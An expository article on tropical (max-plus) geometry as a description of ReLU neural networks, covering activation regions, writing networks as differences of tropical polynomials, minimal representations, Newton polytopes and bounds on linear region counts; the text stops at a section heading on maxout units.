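# Tropical geometry as a description of neural network activation space: what it offers and where its claims are limited

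## ReLU networks, activation space and max-plus arithmetic

Tropical geometry is a branch of mathematics in which the "sum" of two numbers is the larger of them and their "product" is their ordinary sum. Functions written in this arithmetic have graphs made of flat pieces that meet at creases, as do the functions that many neural networks compute. Since 2017, mathematicians and engineers have used tropical geometry to count those pieces and to describe where a classifier changes its answer. Some researchers also hope that the pieces will help explain what a trained network does.

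### Layers and units

A feedforward neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as a score for each possible label, by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a number called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. Training adjusts the weights and biases but not the activation function. If x is the layer's input vector, W its matrix of weights and b its vector of biases, the layer's output is σ(Wx + b), where σ applies the activation function to each entry. The map from x to Wx + b is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant shift, and each entry of Wx + b is the preactivation of one unit.

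Without σ there would be no point in having several layers, because any number of affine layers compose to a single affine map. For two layers, W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂W₁x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, applies a simple nonlinear function, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), to its preactivation u. A unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1 has preactivation 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 on inputs 3 and 4, so it outputs 1. On inputs 1 and 4, its preactivation is −3, so it outputs 0. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) traces the function to Hahnloser and colleagues in 2000 and its first use in neural networks to Nair and Hinton in 2010. Before that, neural networks commonly used an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function.

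A max-pooling unit has no weights and outputs the largest of several other units' outputs, max(u₁, …, uₖ). Huchette and colleagues include an extra 0 in this maximum, which changes nothing when the inputs are ReLU outputs, since those are never negative. A maxout unit, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2013, computes k affine functions of its input, each with its own weights and bias, and outputs the largest. A ReLU unit is a maxout unit with two affine functions, one of which is constantly 0.

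Any network that combines affine maps with these units computes a continuous piecewise linear function: finitely many flat-sided pieces cover the input space, the function is affine on each, and it never jumps. To see why, suppose we know for a certain input which ReLU units are on (positive preactivation) and which are off. A unit that is on copies its preactivation, and a unit that is off outputs 0. So each σ acts like a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, and a network with two hidden layers reduces to

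W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

which is affine in x. With s units there are at most 2ˢ on/off records, hence finitely many formulas. There are no jumps because ReLU is continuous, and chaining continuous functions gives a continuous function. For max pooling and maxout the argument is the same, except that the record has to state which entry won the maximum. The argument breaks down for the logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent, which curve. It also breaks down for the softmax, which often stands at the end of a classifier and turns scores into probabilities, so there the piecewise linear description covers the scores and stops short of the probabilities.

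### Patterns and regions

The outputs of a layer with n units form a vector with n entries, and the n-dimensional space of these vectors is the layer's activation space. An input's activation pattern is the record of which units are on and which are off. The inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. Such a region is always convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. As long as the pattern holds, every preactivation is an affine function of the input, so requiring a unit to be on or off confines the input to one side of a flat boundary. The region is the intersection of these half-spaces and is therefore convex.

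A network with two inputs and three hidden units shows all of this on a small scale:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(x + y − 1).

The three units switch along the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1, which cut the plane into seven regions.

| Unit x | Unit y | Unit x + y − 1 | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | off | x > 0, y ≤ 0, x + y ≤ 1 | x |
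| off | on | off | x ≤ 0, y > 0, x + y ≤ 1 | y |
| on | on | off | x > 0, y > 0, x + y ≤ 1 | x + y |
| on | off | on | y ≤ 0, x + y > 1 | 1 − y |
| off | on | on | x ≤ 0, x + y > 1 | 1 − x |
| on | on | on | x > 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | 1 |

The eighth conceivable pattern, with only the last unit on, never occurs: if neither x nor y is positive, their sum cannot exceed 1.

A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network is one affine function. The seven formulas in the table all differ, so the linear regions and activation regions coincide there. In other networks, one linear region can contain several activation regions. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a different activation pattern on each side of 0 but equals x everywhere, so it has one linear region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that the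 literature often conflates the two notions. They describe a more drastic case in which every unit of some layer is off, so no information from the earlier layers passes through it and many activation regions merge into a single linear region. However, they prove that for generic weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the two counts are usually close.

Linear regions can also be non-convex. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). The function equals 0 on the upper left quadrant, −x on the wedge where y > x > 0, and −y elsewhere. This last region is non-convex because it spans 225 degrees around the origin, and it combines three activation regions.

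Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a region in use, and they give this small network between three and seven regions. The network has seven activation patterns, but two occur only on half-lines where y is exactly 0, which leaves five regions with nonzero area. If the regions must be convex and fit together edge to edge, with the function affine on each, the smallest possible number is four, because the 225-degree piece needs one cut. There are three connected sets with a single formula, and three distinct formulas. Counts of connected sets also depend on whether a region may include its own boundary. The formulas 0 and −y agree on the half-line y = 0, x ≥ 0, so if boundaries are allowed, the region with value 0 can extend along this half-line, which the −y region also contains. Requiring linear regions to be open sets prevents this. The choice of definition matters when counts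 are compared, since published bounds rest on different definitions, and Stargalla and colleagues list some small errors that resulted.

The regions described so far lie in the input space, and the boundaries of the activation regions mark every place where a unit anywhere in the network switches on or off. Someone who studies a hidden layer usually wants to know what the later layers do with its activations. To find out, they can treat the later layers as a separate network whose input space is the hidden layer's activation space. The later units divide this space into regions, and the resulting partition can look nothing like that of the original input space. In the three-unit network, only a weighted sum follows the hidden layer, so the three-dimensional activation space is a single region, while the input plane has seven.

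The two-layer network of Stargalla and colleagues shows how the partitions are related. Its first layer sends (x, y) to the activations h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(y) and h₃ = ReLU(−y). One unit of the second layer has the preactivation h₂ − h₁ − h₃, so in the activation space it switches along the plane h₂ = h₁ + h₃. In the input space, this condition becomes y = ReLU(x), a boundary that follows the negative x-axis to the origin and then turns up the diagonal. More generally, Hanin and Rolnick prove that for almost all choices of weights and biases, a later unit switches along a "bent hyperplane" in the input space, which is flat inside each activation region of the earlier layers and can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier unit.

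Two inputs may therefore lie in different regions of the input space but in the same region of the activation space. For example, the inputs (−1, −1) and (1, −1) differ in whether they turn on the first unit, but they produce the same pattern in the second layer. Parts of the activation space may also be unreachable. No input makes h₂ and h₃ positive at once, so a region in which both are positive has no effect on what the network does. A claim about "the regions of a network" is hard to assess without knowing which space it refers to.

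### Max-plus arithmetic

The tropical sum of two numbers is their maximum, and their tropical product is their ordinary sum. The numbers 2 and 3 have tropical sum 3 and tropical product 5. The usual symbols are ⊕ and ⊙, so 2 ⊕ 3 = 3 and 2 ⊙ 3 = 5. Most of school arithmetic carries over according to a short dictionary:

| Ordinary arithmetic | Max-plus arithmetic |
|---|---|
| a + b | max(a, b) |
| a × b | a + b |
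| 0 | −∞ |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1/a | −a |
| aⁿ | n × a |

Max-plus arithmetic adds −∞ to the real numbers to serve as zero, because max(−∞, a) = a for every a. Multiplication distributes over addition, since a + max(b, c) = max(a + b, a + c). *From Universal Approximation Theorem to Tropical Geometry of Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Chu and Kuo, 2025) also lists the law a ⊕ a = a, which ordinary addition does not satisfy.

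Tropical arithmetic has no general subtraction. Subtracting 3 from 2 tropically would require a number z with max(3, z) = 2, and no such number exists. Tropical addition also cannot always be undone, since max(3, z) = 3 holds for every z up to 3. An arithmetic with addition and multiplication but no general subtraction is called a semiring, and this one is the tropical semiring. Tropical division is ordinary subtraction, so the tropical quotient of 5 by 3 is 2.

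The tropical monomial c ⊙ xᵃ ⊙ yᵇ is the affine function c + ax + by in ordinary notation. A tropical polynomial is a tropical sum of finitely many monomials, so it is the maximum of those affine functions. Strictly, the exponents a and b, which become the slopes, must be whole numbers. Network weights seldom are, so Charisopoulos and Maragos (2018), in *A Tropical Approach to Neural Networks with Piecewise Linear Activations*, allow any real exponent and keep the word "polynomial", although the exact term is "tropical signomial". In this looser sense, a ReLU unit applied to the input is a tropical polynomial with two terms, and a maxout unit with k affine functions is one with k terms.

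Maragos, Charisopoulos and Theodosis (2021), in *Tropical Geometry and Machine Learning*, take the parabola ax² + bx + c and replace its operations by tropical ones, which gives max(a + 2x, b + x, c). With a = −1 and b = c = 0 this is

max(0, x, 2x − 1).

The graph of max(0, x, 2x − 1) is flat at 0 until x = 0, rises with slope 1 to the point (1, 1), and then has slope 2. The breakpoints are where the largest term changes: 0 and x tie at x = 0, and x and 2x − 1 tie at x = 1. Some terms don't affect the graph. In max(0, x, 2x + 1), the middle term is never the largest, so the graph has a single breakpoint, at x = −1/2.

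The same function is the output of a small network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). The sum of two maxima is the maximum over all sums of one term from each, so the network equals max(0, x, x − 1, 2x − 1), and x − 1 drops out because it is always less than x. In tropical arithmetic, ordinary addition is multiplication, so the network's formula factors a tropical quadratic into two linear factors. Its breakpoints, at 0 and 1, correspond to the roots of an ordinary quadratic. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim, in *Combinatorial Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, present the points where terms tie for the maximum as the tropical analogue of a polynomial's roots, and much of tropical geometry studies such points.

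Every tropical polynomial is convex, since a maximum of affine functions can only bend upwards. The three-unit network above bends downwards along x + y = 1 because it subtracts its last unit, so no tropical polynomial equals it. Representing ReLU networks in general requires a tropical quotient, which is the ordinary difference of two tropical polynomials.

### The link to networks, and what it might be for

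Max-plus arithmetic is older than its use in geometry. Maragos and colleagues list earlier uses in automata theory, nonlinear image processing, control and scheduling. French mathematicians, including Dominique Perrin and Jean-Eric Pin, coined the adjective "tropical" to honour their Brazilian colleague Imre Simon, who had pioneered the version that uses minima instead of maxima.

Charisopoulos and Maragos (2017), in *Morphological perceptrons*, applied tropical geometry to networks whose units compute maxima of sums, and to the maxout unit. Two papers followed within four days of each other in May 2018, first *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* by Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018), and then a paper in which Charisopoulos and Maragos treated whole layers of ReLU and maxout units. Zhang and colleagues claimed to be the first to establish the connection. Charisopoulos and Maragos replied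 that they had already encountered it in their earlier paper. The short history in *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar, 2024) supports them, dating the start to 2017 and describing the two 2018 papers as independent extensions. Zhang and colleagues added an exact equivalence for networks of any depth.

Interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by what happens inside it, in terms that a person can follow and check. Linear pieces are appealing for this purpose because their formulas are exact. The table of seven regions shows, for example, that for positive inputs the network adds x and y and caps the result at 1. Huchette and colleagues suggest that one could interpret ReLU networks piece by piece in this way, and they add that researchers are only beginning to answer the questions this raises.

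The translation into max-plus arithmetic holds for a network with random weights exactly as it does for one trained to read handwriting, so having a tropical form does not distinguish the two. The tropical description can help with interpretability only if its details reflect what a network has learned, and not just that it is piecewise linear. These details include the number of regions, their shapes, their arrangement around the data and the affine maps on them.

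## Writing a network as a difference of two max-plus polynomials

Zhang and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with integer weights compute exactly the tropical rational functions, which are differences of two tropical polynomials. In the proof, they construct the two polynomials, f and g, from a given network's weights by applying a rule once per layer.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers fully connected networks with integer weights and real biases. Every activation function must have the form max(u, t), where u is the preactivation and the threshold t is a real number or −∞. A threshold of 0 gives the ReLU, and a threshold of −∞ leaves u unchanged, so the theorem also covers networks whose final layer has no activation function. Each output of such a network equals f − g, where f and g are tropical polynomials in the inputs.

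Zhang and colleagues require the slopes in a tropical polynomial to be nonnegative as well as whole, so even a negative weight in the first layer takes some rearranging. A unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1 computes max(2x − y − 1, 0). Adding y to both entries and subtracting it again outside gives

max(2x − 1, y) − y,

and now neither polynomial has a negative slope. In later layers a negative weight does more damage, because it multiplies a function that already has bends in it. For example, −max(0, x) bends downwards at 0, which no tropical polynomial can do. The construction therefore moves such terms over to g.

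### The layer rule

Suppose that the outputs of one layer already have the form F − G, where F and G are vectors of tropical polynomials. (For the inputs themselves, F = x and G = 0.) The next layer has weight matrix A, biases b and thresholds t. Split A into A₊ − A₋, where A₊ keeps the positive entries, A₋ holds the sizes of the negative ones, and both have zeros elsewhere. The preactivations are then

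(A₊ − A₋)(F − G) + b = (A₊F + A₋G + b) − (A₊G + A₋F).

Write H′ for the first bracket and G′ for the second. The activation function takes the larger of H′ − G′ and t. Adding G′ to both entries and subtracting it outside, as with the single unit above, turns this into max(H′, G′ + t) − G′. The whole rule is

G′ = A₊G + A₋F,
H′ = A₊F + A₋G + b,
F′ = max(H′, G′ + t),

and the new layer's output is F′ − G′, ready for the next round.

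Before the final subtraction, the rule only multiplies by nonnegative whole numbers, adds and takes maxima, so every intermediate expression is a tropical polynomial. Subtraction comes last because the difference of two tropical polynomials need not be a tropical polynomial.

The drawback is that f and g can be much steeper than the network. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs, five units in the first layer and one in the second, in which no weight exceeds 4 in absolute value. Its f has eleven terms, one of which has slope 14 in the first input. The network's slope in that direction cannexceed 7, and subtracting g cancels the rest.

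Max pooling fits the same scheme, although Zhang and colleagues say only that it takes some extra effort. If two units output f₁ − g₁ and f₂ − g₂, then adding g₁ + g₂ to both entries of the maximum gives

max(f₁ − g₁, f₂ − g₂) = max(f₁ + g₂, f₂ + g₁) − (g₁ + g₂).

The ReLU is the special case of the identity with f₂ = g₂ = 0. For a max pool over more than two units, we add the g of every other unit to each fᵢ, take the maximum, and subtract the sum of all the g's. For example, suppose a pool takes the larger of ReLU(2x − y − 1) and ReLU(y − x), which are max(2x − 1, y) − y and max(x, y) − x. The identity gives max(3x − 1, x + y, 2y) − (x + y). At x = 1, y = 4, the units output 0 and 3, and the formula gives 8 − 5 = 3. The same method works for a maxout unit, with preactivations in place of outputs.

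### The three-unit network again

For ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(x + y − 1), the rule is short. All the first-layer weights are 0 or 1, so A₋ and G′ are zero, and F′ consists of max(0, x), max(0, y) and max(0, x + y − 1). The output weights are 1, 1 and −1. The first two polynomials therefore add up to f, and the third becomes g:

f = max(0, x, y, x + y), g = max(0, x + y − 1).

On each linear region, one term of f and one term of g are the largest, and the network equals their difference.

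| Largest term of f | g = 0 (x + y ≤ 1) | g = x + y − 1 (x + y > 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0) | 0 | never occurs |
| x (x > 0, y ≤ 0) | x | 1 − y |
| y (x ≤ 0, y > 0) | y | 1 − x |
| x + y (x > 0, y > 0) | x + y | 1 |

The four terms of f and the two terms of g thus account for all seven affine functions. The formula also separates the two kinds of bend, since the network bends upwards where f switches terms, along the axes, and downwards where g switches terms, along x + y = 1.

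### From the formula back to a network

The converse also holds, so every tropical rational function is the output of a network that meets the three conditions. Zhang and colleagues build the network from the identity

max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q) − ReLU(−q).

The last two units only reassemble q, which a single ReLU would cut off whenever it is negative. A maximum over many terms then works like a knockout tournament in which each round halves the field, so r terms need log₂ r rounds, rounded up. One further layer computes the affine terms and another takes the difference of f and g. If f has r_f terms and g has r_g, the number of layers L, with the output layer included, satisfies

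L ≤ max(⌈log₂ r_f⌉, ⌈log₂ r_g⌉) + 2.

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For the three-unit network, whose two polynomials have four and two terms, the bound is four layers, although two are enough.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee had already proved a very similar result in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2018). That paper shows that ReLU networks with real weights compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions, and that ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ + 1 layers suffice for d inputs. Unlike the tropical bound, this one does not depend on how many terms the function needs. For images of 784 pixels it is 11 layers, whereas the tropical bound for a polynomial with 2¹⁰⁰ terms is 102. The tropical bound is lower for simple functions of many inputs, since a difference of two four-term polynomials needs at most four layers however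 many pixels there are.

With whole-number slopes, the tropical version covers just as much ground. Zhang and colleagues show that a function is tropical rational exactly when it is continuous and piecewise linear with whole-number slopes. They start from a theorem of Tarela and Martínez (1999), by which any continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of its affine pieces. A minimum is itself a tropical quotient, because min(p, q) = (p + q) − max(p, q). For max(0, min(x, y)), this gives

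max(0, x + y − max(x, y)) = max(x, y, x + y) − max(x, y).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ReLU networks are, "modulo trivialities, nothing more than tropical rational maps". This is correct as a statement about functions, but it is equally true of a line graph of monthly rainfall, once its axes are rescaled to make the slopes integers. If we can learn anything about training from the tropical form, it has to come from the particular polynomials f and g.

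### Real weights

Trained weights are not integers, but Zhang and colleagues argue that little is lost by assuming they are. Rational numbers can approximate real weights as closely as one likes, and multiplying rational weights by a common denominator makes them integers. Zhang and colleagues add that scaling all weights and biases by the same positive constant does not affect how the network works.

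That last remark needs a correction for networks with more than one layer, because scaling every weight and bias by the same factor can change where the output crosses zero. For example, ½·ReLU(½x) − 1 crosses zero at x = 4, but doubling both weights and the bias gives ReLU(x) − 2, which crosses zero at x = 2. The weight factors multiply from layer to layer, so the second bias must be multiplied by 4. This gives ReLU(x) − 4, which is four times the original function. In general, each bias must be multiplied by the product of the weight factors up to and including its own layer. All outputs then grow by the same factor, so a classifier that picks the highest score still picks the same label.

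Numbers stored on a computer are already rational, so clearing denominators requires no approximation in practice, but it produces enormous slopes. Weights with three decimal places can need a factor of 1,000 in every layer, which multiplies to 10³⁰ over ten layers.

Tropical signomials allow real exponents, so the weights don't have to be integers. The layer rule works unchanged for signomials, and Zhang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network, whatever its weights, is a difference of two of them. They don't use signomials beyond that proposition because signomials fall outside tropical algebraic geometry, whose theorems they want to apply. In *Tropical Expressivity of Neural Networks*, Lezeau, Walker and colleagues (2024) allow nonnegative rational exponents because they prefer to keep the original weights when their software converts a trained network into symbolic tropical form.

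The restriction to whole-number exponents now looks less important than it did in 2018. In *Minimal Representations of Tropical Rational Functions*, Tran and Wang (2022) allow arbitrary real exponents and find that the proof of the standard theorem on which sets of creases belong to a tropical polynomial still holds word for word.

### The number of terms

Written out in full, f can have very many terms. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of n ReLU units with preactivations u₁, …, uₙ. Each unit outputs max(0, uᵢ), so the sum is one maximum over 2ⁿ terms, one for each set of units that might be on. For n = 100 that is about 10³⁰ terms. Output weights don't add to the count, since 3·max(p, q) = max(3p, 3q).

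Many of these terms may be redundant. Lezeau and colleagues test whether the set of inputs where a term attains the maximum has lower dimension than the input space. If it does, the term can be removed. In max(1, 1 + x, 1 + 2x), the middle term attains the maximum only at x = 0, where it ties with the other two, so removing it doesn't change the function. Tran and Wang prove a formula for the number of terms that remain when the units are in general position, meaning that no special coincidences occur among their weights and biases. With two inputs and 100 units, 5,051 terms remain.

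With enough inputs, none of the terms can be dropped. The sum ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(xₙ) has a different formula for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of signs, so it needs all 2ⁿ terms. The same is true whenever there are at least as many inputs as units and the units are in general position. One example is a layer of 100 units that takes a 784-pixel image as input.

Tran and Wang measure the size of a tropical polynomial in two ways. The first counts the terms left after redundant ones are removed. The second applies to a factored form and adds up the numbers of terms in the factors, then subtracts one for every factor after the first. A sum of n ReLU units is a tropical product of n two-term factors, so its factored size is only n + 1, even when its expanded size is 2ⁿ. The network's weights in effect give f in factored form, and expanding f to read it term by term loses this compactness.

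### One network, many pairs

The pair f, g is also not unique, because adding any tropical polynomial to both leaves f − g unchanged. For example, adding max(x, y) to both polynomials of the three-unit network raises the number of terms that matter from four to six in f and from two to four in g. Both polynomials then have a crease along the diagonal x = y, where the network has none.

Even the layer rule does not completely determine the pair, because A can be split in more than one way. The standard split uses the smallest possible A₊ and A₋, but any nonnegative whole-number matrix B can be added to both, which adds B(F + G) to both H′ and G′.

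Ordinary fractions have the same problem, and cancelling common factors solves it. The fraction 6/4 reduces to 3/2, and a quotient of ordinary polynomials reduces to lowest terms in the same way. Tran and Wang show that tropical quotients in one variable also reduce to lowest terms. A piecewise linear function of one variable bends up at some points and down at others. Giving the upward bends to f and the downward bends to g yields the smallest pair, which is unique up to adding the same affine function to both.

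With two variables, cancelling is no longer enough. Tran and Wang's example is the function max(0, min(x, y)), which came up above. It has the two representations

max(0, x, y, x + y) − max(0, x, y) and max(x, y, x + y) − max(x, y).

The second is smaller, with three terms and two against four and three. But there is no common part in the first pair that one could cancel to reach it. The difference between the two f's is zero except where x and y are both negative, and there it equals the smaller of |x| and |y|. That function bends downwards along the diagonal, so it is not a tropical polynomial. What makes both representations possible is that one tropical polynomial has two factorizations:

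max(0, x) + max(0, y) + max(x, y) = max(0, x, y) + max(x, y, x + y).

Ordinary polynomials factor uniquely, which is why they have lowest terms. Tropical polynomials in two or more variables do not.

### Why upward and downward bends cannot always be separated

A geometric condition explains why the one-variable recipe fails. The creases of max(0, min(x, y)) are three rays from the origin. The function bends upwards along the positive x-axis and the positive y-axis, and downwards along the diagonal between them. We can give each ray an arrow whose length is the size of the change in slope across it, with a minus sign for downward bends. The arrows are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and −(1, 1), which add up to zero. Every continuous piecewise linear function satisfies this balancing condition wherever creases meet.

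Since f and g are piecewise linear, their arrows must balance too. The two upward arrows add to (1, 1), so no convex function bends along only those two rays. Tran and Wang fix this by adding a ray with the arrow (−1, −1) to both f and g, which balances both the upward and the downward bends. This gives f = max(x, y, x + y) and g = max(x, y). They prove that this method always gives a minimal pair for functions on the plane whose pieces are all cones with a common tip. "Minimal" means that no other pair has fewer terms in one polynomial without having more in the other.

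The added ray runs through the quadrant where x and y are both negative. The function is 0 throughout that quadrant, but f and g both switch terms when an input crosses the diagonal. So even a minimal pair can have creases that the network lacks.

### What is known about minimal pairs

Tran and Wang suggested a way to extend their construction beyond the plane, but Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich (2024) prove in *Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions* that the suggested extension does not work. They also point out that no known finite procedure is guaranteed to find a minimal pair for an arbitrary piecewise linear function.

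Brandenburg and colleagues decide in advance where f and g may have creases. They give each permitted crease a number for how strongly f bends there. Each number must be nonnegative and at least as large as the network's own upward bend at that crease, and the numbers must balance wherever creases meet. These conditions are linear, so the solutions form a polyhedron, and they prove that every minimal pair is at one of its corners. Listing the corners therefore finds the smallest pair with creases in the permitted places, but there may be very many corners, and a pair with creases elsewhere may be smaller. They offer no implementation and describe the problem as very challenging even in this restricted form.

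In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches along a complete flat boundary, and the two opposite directions along a line balance each other. Hence f can take the units with positive output weights and g those with negative ones. Brandenburg and colleagues show that this gives the unique minimal pair up to an affine function, once units that switch along the same boundary have been merged. The pair found above for the three-unit network is therefore minimal. Merging matters for a network such as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, so f and g can both be affine.

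They find the same uniqueness for some functions that take more than one hidden layer to compute. The median of three numbers is the sum of the two largest minus the largest:

max(x + y, x + z, y + z) − max(x, y, z).

This is its unique minimal pair, and both halves have a plain meaning.

Tran and Wang note, however, that even minimal pairs are not unique in general. Measuring size by volume instead of by number of terms does not solve this. *Minimum Volumes of Tropical Rational Functions* (2024) assigns a volume to each pair and gives a function on the plane with at least two different pairs of smallest volume.

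### What this costs an interpreter

The number of terms in f, the places where f has creases and the value of f at an input all depend on which pair (f, g) is used to represent the network. For example, a term of f that is the largest on all pictures of cats may be split in two or merged with its neighbour in another pair for the same network. Only what f − g determines is the same for every pair. This includes the affine function on each linear region, the net bend at each crease, and the set of inputs where f equals g, which is the decision boundary for a two-class network with threshold 0.

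With the standard split, the layer rule gives each network one pair of max-plus polynomials, which reflects the network's weights as well as its function. Conclusions drawn from that pair may therefore not carry over to another network that computes the same function. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, and the rule turns it into the pair max(0, x) + x and max(0, x), while a network that copies x directly gives x and 0.

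With one hidden layer, the researcher can avoid this difficulty by using the unique minimal pair, which separates the units that raise the output from those that lower it. Networks with several hidden layers usually have no such pair. A crease in f could then be a real change in the network's behaviour or an artefact that g cancels, and the researcher can only tell by computing f − g.

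## Newton polytopes, region counts and the depth a network needs

A tropical polynomial can have too many terms to read one by one, but its terms also define a geometric shape, the Newton polytope. Mathematicians have used this shape to bound the number of linear regions a network can have and to work out how many layers it needs.

### Plotting the terms

A term c + a·x has slope vector a and constant c. The Newton polytope of a tropical polynomial is the convex hull of its slope vectors, the smallest convex set that contains them all. For max(0, x, 2x − 1) the slopes are 0, 1 and 2, so the Newton polytope is the segment from 0 to 2. The function max(0, x, 2x + 1) has the same Newton polytope but one breakpoint instead of two, so the slopes alone do not determine the regions.

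Zhang and colleagues bring in the constants with a standard construction:

1. Lift each slope vector by appending its constant as an extra coordinate, which acts as a height.
2. Take the convex hull of the lifted points and keep only the faces visible from above.
3. Project these faces back down onto the Newton polytope.

The projected faces cut the Newton polytope into cells, which form the dual subdivision. For max(0, x, 2x − 1), the lifted points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, −1). The upper side of their hull has two edges, which join the first point to the second and the second to the third, so the dual subdivision has three vertices. For max(0, x, 2x + 1), the last point is (2, 1), and the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) passes above the middle point. The middle point is therefore not a vertex of the dual subdivision, and removing the term x leaves the function unchanged.

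The construction works because c + a·x is the inner product of the lifted point (a, c) with the vector (x, 1), so the largest term at an input x comes from the lifted point furthest in the direction (x, 1). This direction always points upwards, so a term can be the only largest one only if its lifted point is a vertex on the upper side, and every such vertex gives the only largest term at some x. The vertices of the dual subdivision therefore correspond one to one to the linear regions of the tropical polynomial.

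The creases appear in the picture as well. The set of inputs where two or more terms tie for the maximum is the tropical hypersurface, and each of its flat pieces is perpendicular to an edge of the dual subdivision. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with

max(2, x + 2, y + 2, x + y + 2, 2x + 1, 2y + 1).

The Newton polytope is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Four of the lifted points have height 2 and form a flat square, from which two triangles slope down to the remaining points. The dual subdivision has a square, two triangles and six vertices, so the function has six linear regions. The square corresponds to the input (0, 0), where four regions meet, and the triangles to (1, 0) and (0, 1), at each of which three regions meet.

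In the three-unit network ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(x + y − 1), the polynomial f = max(0, x, y, x + y) has the four corners of the unit square as its slope vectors. All its constants are 0, so the lifted square is flat and undivided. The square's four corners correspond to the four quadrants of the input plane. The Newton polytope of g = max(0, x + y − 1) is the diagonal segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The segment's two ends correspond to the two regions of g, and the crease x + y = 1 is perpendicular to the segment.

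### Layers as operations on polytopes

The ordinary sum of two tropical polynomials is their tropical product. It has a term for every pair made of one term from each polynomial, and the slopes and constants of the pair add. Its lifted polytope is therefore the Minkowski sum of the two lifted polytopes, the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. The maximum of two tropical polynomials has the terms of both, so its polytope is the convex hull of the union of their polytopes. Multiplying a tropical polynomial by a positive weight scales its polytope. In the three-unit network, max(0, x) corresponds to a horizontal segment and max(0, y) to a vertical one, and their Minkowski sum is the unit square of f.

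The layer rule from the previous section uses only these operations. In the first layer, each entry of H′ and G′ is affine, so its polytope is a single point. Each entry of F′ is the maximum of two affine functions, so its polytope is a line segment. In the second layer, the entries of H′ and G′ are weighted sums of first-layer polynomials, so their polytopes are Minkowski sums of line segments, which are called zonotopes. (In the plane, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long.) Taking the maximum then gives the convex hull of two zonotopes. Each further layer takes Minkowski sums and then convex hulls.

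The dual subdivision describes a single tropical polynomial, but a network is a difference f − g of two such polynomials. Montúfar, Ren and Zhang (2021), in *Sharp bounds for the number of regions of maxout networks*, use the sum f + g instead. If the sum of two convex functions is affine on a region, both functions are affine there, and so is their difference. Each region of f + g therefore lies inside one linear region of the network, so the number of upper vertices in the polytope of f + g is an upper bound on the number of linear regions.

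For the three-unit network, the polytope of f + g is the Minkowski sum of three segments, which run from the origin to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, −1). This sum is a slanted box with eight vertices, one for each conceivable on/off record. The vertex (1, 1, −1) lies directly below (1, 1, 0), so only the other seven are visible from above. The hidden vertex corresponds to the record in which only the third unit is on, the one record that never occurs.

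### The most regions a ReLU network can have

For n units in one hidden layer and d inputs, Zhang and colleagues use a known theorem about zonotopes to show that there are at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

linear regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n units. With two inputs it is easy to see why. Each unit switches along a line. The nth line crosses the earlier ones in at most n − 1 points, which divide it into n pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. So three lines give at most 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 regions. With more inputs the argument is the same, except that the earlier boundaries cut the new one into regions of one dimension less.

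Multiplying the single-layer bounds gives an upper bound on the number of regions for a network with several hidden layers. On any one region of the earlier layers, the next layer's preactivations are affine functions of the d inputs, so the next layer can cut that region into no more pieces than it could cut the whole input space.

| Hidden layers, with two inputs | Upper bound on linear regions |
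|---|---|
| 3 units | 7 |
| 10 units | 56 |
| 30 units | 466 |
| three layers of 10 units | 56³ = 175,616 |

The last two networks have the same number of units, but the bound permits many more regions when the units are in successive layers. For layers of equal width, it grows polynomially with the width and exponentially with the number of layers. The bound doesn't help when a layer has no more units than there are inputs, because the sum is then the number of on/off records.

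Zhang and colleagues state that their bound does not improve on the one Raghu and colleagues published in 2017 and is more restrictive because it assumes integer weights. They aimed to show that tropical geometry could reproduce the bound. The layer-by-layer argument above needs no tropical geometry, so the bound by itself is weak evidence that the tropical description adds anything.

Some networks come fairly close to the bound. Montúfar and colleagues construct deep maxout networks whose early layers fold the input space onto itself. One such network has two inputs and three layers of ten units, and each unit takes the larger of two affine functions. Each of the first two layers can map 25 parts of a square onto the whole square, so each region that the last layer makes appears 625 times in the input space. The last layer can make 56 regions, which gives at least 35,000 in total, while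 the upper bound is again 175,616. These weights are specially designed, and networks with typical weights have far fewer regions.

### Maxout units and a new result

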